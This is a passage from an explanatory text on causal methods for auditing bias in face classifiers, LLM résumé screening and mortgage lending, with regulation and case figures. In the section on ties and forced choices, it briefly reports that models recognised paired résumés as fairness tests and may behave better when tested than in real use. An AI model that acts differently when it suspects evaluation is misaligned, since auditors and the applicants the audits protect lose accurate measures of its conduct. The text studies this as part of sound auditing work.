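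This is confounding, with region of origin as the common cause, and comparing women with the same hair length removes the false association. Unlike suburb in the study of pay, hair length isn't a collider, since the classifier's answer can't change anyone's hair. (If the complaint is about race and not skin colour alone, hairstyle may be a mediator, and people disagree about whether an auditor should hold such things fixed.)

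### How much hair length explains

Hair length probably doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, at least for IBM's classifier. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research tested a later version of the classifier on 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments, sorting the women by hair length as well as skin colour (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018).

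| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 25% | 10% |
| Long hair | 8% | 0.5% |

Unlike in the invented table, a gap remains in each row. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 72% of the darker-skinned women and 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired. Those shares imply an overall gap of about 15 points, and giving darker-skinned women the same mix of hair lengths as lighter-skinned women would close only 4 of those points. The paper's overall accuracies fit a bigger difference in hair length, roughly 56% against 11%. Hair would then account for 8 points out of 16, so at least half the gap remains on either calculation.

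They also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The better of these was about 80% accurate for darker-skinned women and over 95% accurate for everyone else. They conclude that hair length isn't the cause of the gap. The result shows that the gap can arise without hair, but it is weak evidence about how IBM's classifier uses hair, because the new classifiers were trained on images without it.

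Their most direct test was to recolour the skin in real portraits. Nearly all the variation in skin colour lay in the brightness of the pixels, so they changed only the brightness of the skin. Lightening it corrected the answer for 9 of 212 darker-skinned women with the more realistic of their two methods, and for 5 with the simpler one.

Muthukumar and colleagues call this effect minimal, which is a fair description of the average. But the software had originally misclassified only about 37 of these women, so 9 is about a quarter of the errors. The realistic method also lowered the average "male" score by a small but statistically detectable amount. Skin colour may well have determined the result for a few of the women, even though it explains little of the gap between the groups. An auditor with a complaint from one of the nine should look at that woman's pair of pictures rather than the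 average.

Muthukumar and colleagues found signs that gender classifiers rely on lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up, and they suspect that differences in facial structure also separate the groups. The matched faces of 2020 don't rule this out, because darkening the skin of a generated face need not give it the face shape of someone from Senegal.

### Beards and earrings

The generator sometimes changed features it wasn't meant to change. When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. This may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men, since the beard was another sign that the face was male. The raters had recorded facial hair, so the regression could partly adjust for it.

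Earrings are a more serious problem. The generator tended to add them when it changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the raters hadn't recorded earrings. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do unusually well on dark-skinned women, the group on which classifiers did worst in *Gender Shades*. The experiment could therefore have missed a real effect of skin colour.

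Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't run the commercial classifiers on their generated faces because companies can change their software without notice, which would prevent other researchers from repeating the tests. Their own classifiers made similar errors to the commercial ones on the portraits, but two systems can share an error pattern for different reasons, so the negligible effect of skin colour was shown only for their two research models. The outcome also differs from a refused loan. Being called a man by a program is an insult and may cause trouble if another system relies on the answer, but neither audit measured whether anyone gained or lost anything as a result.

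### Who bears the errors

The experiment doesn't refute the figures in *Gender Shades*. IBM's 2017 software misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women in six parliaments, whether the cause was their skin, their hair or the shape of their cheeks. Someone deciding whether to buy the software needs to know that, because it will have to classify her customers with whatever hair they have. Comparing error rates shows her whether groups fare differently.

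However, the answer applies only to people like those in the portraits. In the invented example, the gap would disappear in a country where women of every skin colour wore their hair the same way, even though the classifier had not changed.

The two audits also suggest different repairs. Error rates by skin colour suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers. If the invented classifier became as accurate on short hair as it is on long hair, both groups' error rates would fall to 5%, with the larger drop for darker-skinned women.

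### Face recognition and race

Three years later, an experiment of the same kind did find racial differences, in a different task. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested software that decides whether two pictures show the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 generated faces, one male and one female for each of three racial groups (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, which gave 10,200 pictures.

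Generated faces don't belong to real people, so Liang and colleagues had nine people judge whether each pair of pictures showed the same person. They dropped the two highest and two lowest judgements, averaged the other five, and treated the average as the correct answer. From 48,000 pairs, they calculated how often the software failed to match two pictures of the same person and how often it matched pictures of different people.

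All three research models tested were most accurate on white faces and less accurate on Black and East Asian ones. One model did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. Differences were smaller when only the lighting changed.

This is compatible with the result of the 2020 experiment. Recognising a person is a different task from guessing a gender, and the later experiment changed race as a whole, including associated facial features, while the earlier one changed skin tone. The later result is therefore less informative about which feature is responsible. But Liang and colleagues found similar trends after removing the hair from the pictures, so hairstyle is unlikely to be the main cause.

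Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender with labels from an automatic classifier, whose biases can leak into the generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues had relied on human raters for this reason, and mostly avoided the problem. Liang and colleagues also couldn't make sure that their raters came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to recognise members of their own group more easily. The raters' judgements showed no significant differences between groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

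*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) reused these faces to study CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits a picture. Race, gender and age all affected how strongly CLIP associated a face with words such as "friendly", and the scores for Black women were the most extreme. Smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. If younger people smile more in photographs, someone auditing ordinary photographs could mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of age.

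### Newer audits and imperfect edits

More detailed records of real photographs can reduce confounding without generated faces. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people from 81 countries or areas, and recorded hair, pose, lighting and many other details. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles were unusual for their gender, which supports the hair-length explanation. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to that group's more varied hairstyles.

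They also found that software for detecting people in pictures did better on darker skin in their photographs, but better on lighter skin in an older collection. For one detector, the difference by skin colour was no longer significant among photographs that showed most of the body. Such comparisons can adjust only for recorded features, so an unrecorded one could still make the results misleading.

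An experiment doesn't require the auditor to record every feature, but the edit must change only what the auditor intends. A flip test on the loan records changes one number. Editing skin colour in a picture can change other features too, and the difference between the two outputs then includes their effects.

Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces in small steps and ran them through four programs that score image quality. On 54 generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin. On 210 real photographs, it favoured lighter skin, but less than a sixth as strongly, and it mainly lowered a picture's score for any change to the skin, lighter or darker. A second scorer's preference also reversed.

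Xu then applied the same change in brightness to everything in the picture except the skin, a check that other auditors could copy. The LAION score fell by a similar amount, so most of the apparent effect of skin colour came from the editing itself. Other sets of generated faces may not have this problem. In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and Das Gupta (2025) report strong agreement between their face-recognition results on 10,000 synthetic faces and those on real photographs.

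In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, covering five races and two genders, with the same clothes and background. They then gave AI models a portrait with a short biography and asked for a salary. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary. The largest racial gaps were for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who weren't white. In other occupations the gaps shrank or reversed.

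The same experiment shows that ordinary photographs can mislead in either direction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated salary bands, the gap between its answers for Black people and its answers overall was about five times as large on an older set of uncontrolled photographs as on the edited ones. But when it estimated education, the gap was about twice as large on the edited photographs.

Chen and colleagues found that the editor had produced the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases. They acknowledge that it sometimes also altered a person's apparent age, expression or hair. If a face looks five years younger after the edit, some of the change in salary may be an effect of age.

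## Language models that read job applications

Changing the name on a résumé is a cleaner edit than changing a face in a photograph, because every other word can stay the same. Economists used this method to test employers long before it was applied to software. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés, some under names common among white Americans and some under names common among Black Americans. The résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (recounted in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

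Some employers now use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to read applications and recommend whom to interview. The same test works on these models, and an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names as often as she likes, because earlier submissions don't affect the model's response. The economists could only compare averages over many applications, since an employer who received one résumé twice under different names would notice.

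### The effect of a name on one résumé

Let N = 1 if a résumé carries a name common among Black Americans and N = 0 if it carries one common among white Americans. Let r stand for the rest of the résumé, and let Ŷ = 1 if the model recommends an interview. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. The flip test therefore has to compare probabilities:

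δ(r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(N = 1), r) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(N = 0), r)

This is the controlled direct effect of the name for one résumé. To estimate it, the auditor runs each version many times and subtracts one version's share of favourable answers from the other's. Here are four invented résumés, with 100 runs of each version.

| Résumé | Yes with white name | Yes with Black name | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
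| Accounts clerk | 70 | 50 | −20 points |
| Warehouse assistant | 40 | 60 | +20 points |
| Nurse | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Sales associate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 53.75 | 53.75 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, but a Black accounts clerk's name lowers her chance of an interview by 20 percentage points.

Measuring a small effect on one résumé takes many runs. When the chance of a yes is near 50%, 100 runs of each version give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference between them, too large to detect a 2-point effect. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 5,000 runs of each version. That may be feasible for a single complaint, but most audits divide their runs among many résumés instead.

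Repeated runs also show how often a model changes its answer to the same input. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of medical advice, cites an experiment in which a clinical program changed its action on 8.7% of repeats. If swapping names changed 9% of answers in a system like that, the names might have had no effect.

### Fourteen models, one reversal

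The largest paired test of language models closely follows the design of the field experiments. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 complete pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. Each of fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to every application.

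The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the employers in the later field experiment. Of the thirteen models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The two smallest of those nine gaps are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

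Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to improve models' behaviour after initial training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since the gap was 2.12 points in favour of white names in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and almost zero in 2026. But the audit includes only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence about that whole generation of models, and it doesn't test what caused the change.

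The averages also hide many differences within pairs, because differences in opposite directions offset each other. The table counts the pairs in which only one applicant got a yes. For the second and third models, the number in each direction follows from the reported totals and gaps.

| Model | Only the white name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for white names |
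| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 0.67 points for Black names |

Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of its pairs, five times its average gap, and in 1,460 of those pairs the difference went against the direction of the average. These counts can't replace δ(r), however, because the models answered once per application at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer. At that setting, a name that lowers the chance of a yes from 51% to 49% turns a yes into a no, while one that lowers it from 95% to 60% leaves the answer at yes. If an employer uses that setting, the applicant does lose the interview in the first case, but the count is a poor measure of how strongly the model responds to the name.

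### Thirty-six comparisons and no clear difference

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set out to check whether a finding about charitable aid also holds for hiring. An earlier study had reported that models allocating aid favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the same were true of hiring, auditors could find bias in either direction by choosing the format.

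The researchers chose their main test before collecting any data. Five models read applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, and responded in three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates. Each field had 12 basic applications, which appeared under 40 names covering four racial groups and both sexes. Each combination of field and format had four planned contrasts, one each for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants, making 36 comparisons in total. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

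The reversal didn't appear either. The contrast between Black and white applicants differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a modest reversal, so they collected more rankings for hiring. These ruled out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but a penalty that large remains possible for loans and medical care.

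A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as race or sex. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the data don't establish which effect is larger. Whether candidates were rated or ranked made no detectable difference, although Young and Matthews describe the effect of list position as a result of that choice.

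One side experiment nearly led to a false finding of discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants. The experiment was designed to prevent confounding, but the schedule had given Black names weaker applications, which had scored 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to 0.01.

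### How both audits can be right

The result for GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't conflict with the second audit, which tested only recent models. The nine gaps in favour of Black names are harder to reconcile with it. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate the gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions at −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. That interval excludes an average gap of a full point in either direction, so too little data doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

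The most likely explanation is that the two audits sampled different decisions. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only when the application is borderline. Most of the 12 hiring applications may have been clear acceptances or refusals for a given model, whatever the name. The other audit used thousands of combinations of job and applicant, so it probably included far more borderline cases. A narrow interval from 12 applications is good evidence about those 12, but not necessarily about other applications.

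The audits also tested different models, with only Qwen3.5-397B in both. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the first audit and rated Black applicants 0.03 standard deviations higher in the second, where the interval just reached zero. Across all five models in the second audit, Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction. Together, the audits suggest that a name has a small average effect on recent models, more often in favour of Black applicants than against them. An employer's own model, instructions and applicants may give a different result.

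### Ties, forced choices and obvious tests

Showing a model identical résumés side by side under different names is a poor test because the model can declare a tie. In the second audit, the models did so for every set of four applications that were identical except for race or a hobby. When the models were later asked the purpose of such requests, their answers described 89% of the sets that differed by race as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the sets that also varied in quality and none of the single applications. The sets of varying quality and the single applications are therefore more informative, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

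In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models choose between résumés with signs of different ethnic backgrounds, with no ties allowed. The models selected candidates from minority backgrounds 0.39 times as often as those with an Anglo background. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is correct for an employer who reads applications one at a time. But an employer with one interview left to offer has to break ties, and software that keeps breaking them against the same group would harm that group.

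Even measures computed from the same résumés can disagree. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found that changes in candidates' scores stayed within tolerance, while some measures of their rank produced borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, which had no added sign of a protected attribute.

### Summaries that carry a name's influence

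An employer may never show a name to the model that makes the recommendation. One model summarises the résumé, and another model or a recruiter reads the summary. The summary is then a mediator:

name → summary → Ŷ

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million summaries using names from eight groups, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and one evaluation of how well the applicant suited the job. The summaries almost never mentioned the name. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluation varied more. For the same applicant for a chief executive job, one version listed "the ability to direct staff" and another "staff management".

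Two language models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored applicants from 1 to 10, reading either the original résumé or a summary that one of the two had written. To see how often the name changed the result, Nghiem and colleagues counted how many of the eight versions of an application, k, reached a pass mark of 6, and calculated

flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

because eight versions form 28 pairs. If three versions pass, 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) disagree. When the judges saw only the evaluative sentence from Gemma's summaries, the average flip rate was 8.8% for one judge and 10.2% for the other. With the original résumés it was 5.6% and 2.9%.

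Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the original résumés. When they read only the evaluative sentence, that pattern disappeared for one judge and was negligible for the other. The summaries would look like an improvement if only group averages were compared, but with the summaries, more individual decisions depended on which version the judge read.

It is less clear how much of this the name caused. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the evaluative sentence unusually much, the sentence also changed unusually much when the model ran again with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues regard this instability as a violation of counterfactual fairness. Under the definition of δ(r), though, a difference that comes only from randomness isn't an effect of the name, because it would average out over repeated runs. The applicant still has reason to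 complain that her interview depended on luck, but this isn't a complaint about discrimination.

### What a name tells the model

Nobody's race changes when an auditor replaces a name, so δ(r) measures the effect of a signal. A name may suggest race, but it can also suggest social class, age or a foreign origin:

name → inferred race → Ŷ

name → inferred class → Ŷ

If the Black names on an auditor's list also sound poorer than the white names, the test measures the effects of race and class together. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they use have social connotations that they can't separate from race. The test can also miss an effect. If a model doesn't associate a name with any race, the test will find no effect, even if the model would respond to race when the résumé stated it.

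Using several names for each group prevents one unusual name from determining the result. In the second audit, leaving out any one of the 40 names moved the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. But more names don't help if the whole list shares the same connotation. To address this, an auditor could choose names that differ in class within each race, or signal race in another way, such as membership of a professional association. Young and Matthews describe a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions.

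Some evidence suggests that models respond to what names imply about people and not just to their spelling. Nghiem and colleagues found that large changes in wording were less common between two names associated with the same race than between names associated with different races, while a difference in the names' length had no effect.

The effect of the name may be close to what an applicant called Lakisha wants to know, since an employer who rejects her because her name sounds poor and Black has rejected her because of her name. Whether a court should call all of that effect race discrimination is harder to say, and depends partly on whether anyone can separate race from the traits associated with it.

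### Résumés without names

Some employers remove names before anyone reads the applications, but a model can often infer an applicant's background anyway. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, changing only a section of additional information about community work, activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier research had attributed most of the leaked information about applicants' backgrounds to the languages they declared.

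Overall, the models identified the intended background (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit. With the subtlest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69% for another.

A name swap can't detect discrimination that works through these clues, because it leaves them in place. Suppose a model takes 10 points off any applicant who volunteers at a Vietnamese community centre, and a résumé that mentions this scores 70 instead of 80. It scores 70 under a Vietnamese name and 70 under an Anglo name, so the effect of the name is zero. The auditor would have to change the volunteering too, and first decide whether it is a proxy or a qualification. (For a job in community work, it could well be a qualification.)

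A model that can infer an applicant's background may not use it to judge the application. When Chen and Xiao asked the models to score the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Their test of shortlisting was less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

### Selection rates among real applicants

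American regulators have traditionally looked at who gets selected. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | group) / P(Ŷ = 1 | most selected group)

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 calls for scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. The ratio measures a conditional association, so it reflects every difference between the applicants, from their experience to the clues in their hobbies. It can therefore reveal a disparity that a name swap misses, but it can't show that group membership caused the disparity.

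The ratio is also insensitive to small effects when the software selects many people. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points would bring the ratio below 0.8 only if the model selected fewer than about 11% of white applicants.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, calculated impact ratios for about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software, made by pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played online games rather than on their résumés, so it couldn't be tested by swapping names. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

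The result changed when they examined each job separately. After correction for the number of jobs tested, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana explains the pattern with the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. These invented figures show how the two imbalances can cancel out.

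| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 for white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Separate ratios for each job are an improvement, but they still don't identify the applicants whose race affected the decision. Correcting the decisions about those applicants may not fix the ratio, either. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reversed the decisions that its flip test had flagged, and the impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below the legal standard, because the supposedly legitimate qualifications were correlated with the protected attributes.

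### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* relies on impact ratios. It forbids employers to use an automated tool that substantially helps them screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city about the tool.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains the audit requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The data must come from real use of the tool, unless there is too little for a statistically significant audit. In that case, the auditor may use test data, for which the agency has set no standards. A paired-résumé test could probably qualify, but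 auditors don't have to run one.

The guidance allows an audit to pool data from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of job, so an audit of the invented tool above could report a ratio of 1.00. It also forbids auditors to infer anyone's race, and only about 40% of applicants in the pymetrics data had stated theirs. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

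Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the agency that enforces the law had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has since become more aggressive in general, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients in November to expect this to continue. The law's requirements seem not to have changed, since the agency's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still lists the audit, the published summary and the notices.

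The federal government has meanwhile turned against liability for disparate impact, the idea behind these ratios. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put this liability under scrutiny. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcing it contradicts the main federal law on employment discrimination. If this continues, name swaps may become more valuable to complainants, because they are evidence of different treatment and not only of unequal rates.

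Private lawsuits continue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. In New York City, an applicant who believes a tool rejected her because of her race can complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The agency that enforces the audit law would only refer her to the commission.

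## Mortgage approvals and software that is not told the applicant's race

American mortgage lenders have to disclose far more about the people they reject than employers do. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most lenders send the government a record of every application, including the decision and the applicant's income and, usually, race. An auditor can therefore compare refusal rates across most of the market without access to the lenders' software.

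*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes an audit of these records by The Markup, an investigative news organisation. The audit found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white ones. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential records and found a much smaller gap. Software screens most applications without receiving anyone's race, which complicates the case.

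### An audit without credit scores

The Markup studied 2.4 million applications from 2019 for loans to buy a home the applicant meant to live in. All were for conventional loans, which the government doesn't insure. Like Balakrishnan and colleagues in their study of errors on faces, The Markup used a logistic regression. It compared the odds of refusal among people with the same recorded features, such as income, loan size, property value and the share of income spent on debts. The Markup says it held 17 factors fixed, but its list of 17 includes race.

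Compared with similar white applicants, the odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants, 1.7 times for Native Americans, 1.5 times for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 1.4 times for Latinos. Odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of approval, so when the odds are 1.8 times as high, the refusal rate is less than 80% higher. For example, if lenders refuse 8% of white applicants, the odds are 8/92, or 0.087. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.157, or a refusal rate of 13.5%, which is about 70% higher than 8%.

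The Markup wrote, in an article carried by the local broadcaster News 12, that the applicants of colour "looked almost exactly the same on paper" as the white ones. That goes too far, because applicants' paperwork includes credit scores, which The Markup didn't have. To protect applicants' privacy, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removes the scores from the records it releases. The bureau calculated that Black applicants had a median score of 694 in 2019, nearly 60 points below the median for white applicants.

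The industry's reply concentrated on this omission. The Mortgage Bankers Association objected in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that the audit ignored credit scores and credit histories, and left out government-insured loans, which help people with low scores and small down payments. Fairway, one of the lenders with the widest gaps, said that its own analysis controlled for credit and found no significant difference. The objection about credit scores is good, though the lenders' trade groups had earlier opposed the government's plan to collect the scores.

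The audit also provides little evidence about any one applicant. The lender loanDepot told Crystal Marie McDaniels, a Black woman buying a home in Charlotte, that her loan wouldn't go ahead, then approved it after several emails from her employer. The company denied that race affected the decision. The Markup found that Black applicants in Charlotte had 50% higher odds of refusal, but that figure can't show whether race affected loanDepot's treatment of McDaniels.

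### How a missing variable changes the gap

In a simple linear model, leaving out the credit score adds a definite amount to the gap:

gap found = δ + γ × d

Here δ is the direct effect of being Black on the chance of refusal, γ is the change in that chance per extra point of credit score, and d is Black applicants' average credit score minus that of white applicants who match them on everything recorded. Suppose each extra point lowers the chance of refusal by 0.1 percentage points, and Black applicants' scores are on average 40 points lower than those of matching white applicants. Then γ × d = −0.1 × −40 = 4, so the gap in the audit is 4 percentage points even if no lender considers race.

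The credit score is probably a mediator here, because race can affect a person's credit history through jobs, wealth and access to banks. The Markup's figure therefore includes some of the effect race has through credit history. That would be acceptable in a measure of the total effect, but it makes the figure too large as a measure of how lenders treat applicants who differ only in race.

Adding a control can also hide discrimination. The Markup controlled for the share of white residents in the neighbourhood. If a lender avoids Black neighbourhoods, it denies Black applicants loans because of where they want to buy, and this control removes those denials from the measured gap.

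### Nine million applications with the scores included

Bhutta and colleagues, three economists at the Federal Reserve, studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Their data included each applicant's credit score and the screening software's recommendation. The table shows how much more often lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in percentage points, as more controls are added.

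| Controls | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender, county and other features | 2 | 1 |

The remaining gap, which Bhutta and colleagues call "excess denials", was 1.4 points for Asian applicants. A comparable study of the early 1990s by Munnell and colleagues found excess denials of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

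Adding 2 points to a refusal rate of 8% raises the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.3, which is also well below the 1.8 The Markup found in the public records. The comparison is approximate because the two audits cover different loans. But the excess denials were roughly the same for conventional and government-insured loans, which suggests that the missing credit scores matter more than the missing types of loan.

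Lenders refused about 18 of every 100 Black applicants in these records. If all the excess denials were due to discrimination, race would account for a net 2 of those 18, but the records don't show which applicants were refused because of their race.

### What the software's verdict reveals

A lender normally enters an application into one of three programs, which belong to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-controlled companies that together buy about half of all American mortgages. The program estimates the risk of default, checks the application against the loan scheme's rules and makes a recommendation. An underwriter at the lender then decides, and may apply tougher standards than the program does, which lenders call overlays.

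Bhutta and colleagues describe the two decisions with a pair of functions, which in slightly simplified form are

software's refusal = g(X, U)

lender's refusal = h(X, U, W, A) + chance

X stands for the features in the researchers' data, such as credit score. U stands for risk factors that the software receives but the researchers don't, such as savings left after the purchase. W stands for anything that only the lender considers. A is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one.

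Because g doesn't depend on A, the software can help to detect missing variables. If it refuses more Black applicants than white applicants with the same X, the two groups must differ in U. Bhutta and colleagues found such a gap of 1.5 points for Black applicants, and almost none for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software therefore rated Black applicants as somewhat riskier, based on factors that the researchers' data don't record. Whether they were in fact riskier depends on how well the software uses those factors.

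This gap doesn't simply explain 1.5 of the 2 points of excess denials, because the 2 points are already adjusted for the software's recommendation. Factors in U could produce excess denials only if lenders apply stricter standards to them than the software does. Suppose one lender follows the software exactly and another also requires six months' savings. If 5% of white applicants and 8% of otherwise identical Black applicants lack the savings, the stricter lender's denial rate is 3 points higher for Black applicants, even though it doesn't consider race. The other lender denies both groups at the same rate.

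To see whether real lenders follow this pattern, Bhutta and colleagues measured the strictness of the 100 largest lenders by how often each refused white applicants with the same features. Stricter lenders had larger excess denials of Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), and the least strict had almost none. In a smaller set of 48 lenders, borrowers from the stricter ones also fell behind on payments less often than similar borrowers elsewhere. This is good evidence that hidden risk factors explain part of the 2-point gap, but it doesn't show that they explain all of it, because a lender that often overrules the software also has more opportunities to overrule it unevenly.

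Other comparisons gave little sign of prejudice. Excess denials were no lower at online lenders, where applicants don't meet anyone in person. They were somewhat higher in places where people made more racist internet searches, but so were the software's unexplained refusals, which can't be due to hostility.

The lenders' stated reasons leave open the possibility of more unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed excess denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Bhutta and colleagues also found that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service. If staff help white applicants complete their paperwork but don't help Black applicants, the files will differ before anyone compares them, and a regression that takes the files as given will miss the discrimination.

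### Two decision-makers, two direct effects

The software and the lender each have a direct effect of race. For the software it is

g(x, u) − g(x, u) = 0

for every applicant, because changing the applicant's race changes none of the inputs. Nobody needs to run a flip test to find this out, and the software also passes the "but for" test of direct discrimination. Fair lending rules prohibit the three programs from using neighbourhood too, so the most obvious proxy is missing as well.

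For the lender, the direct effect is

h(x, u, w, 1) − h(x, u, w, 0)

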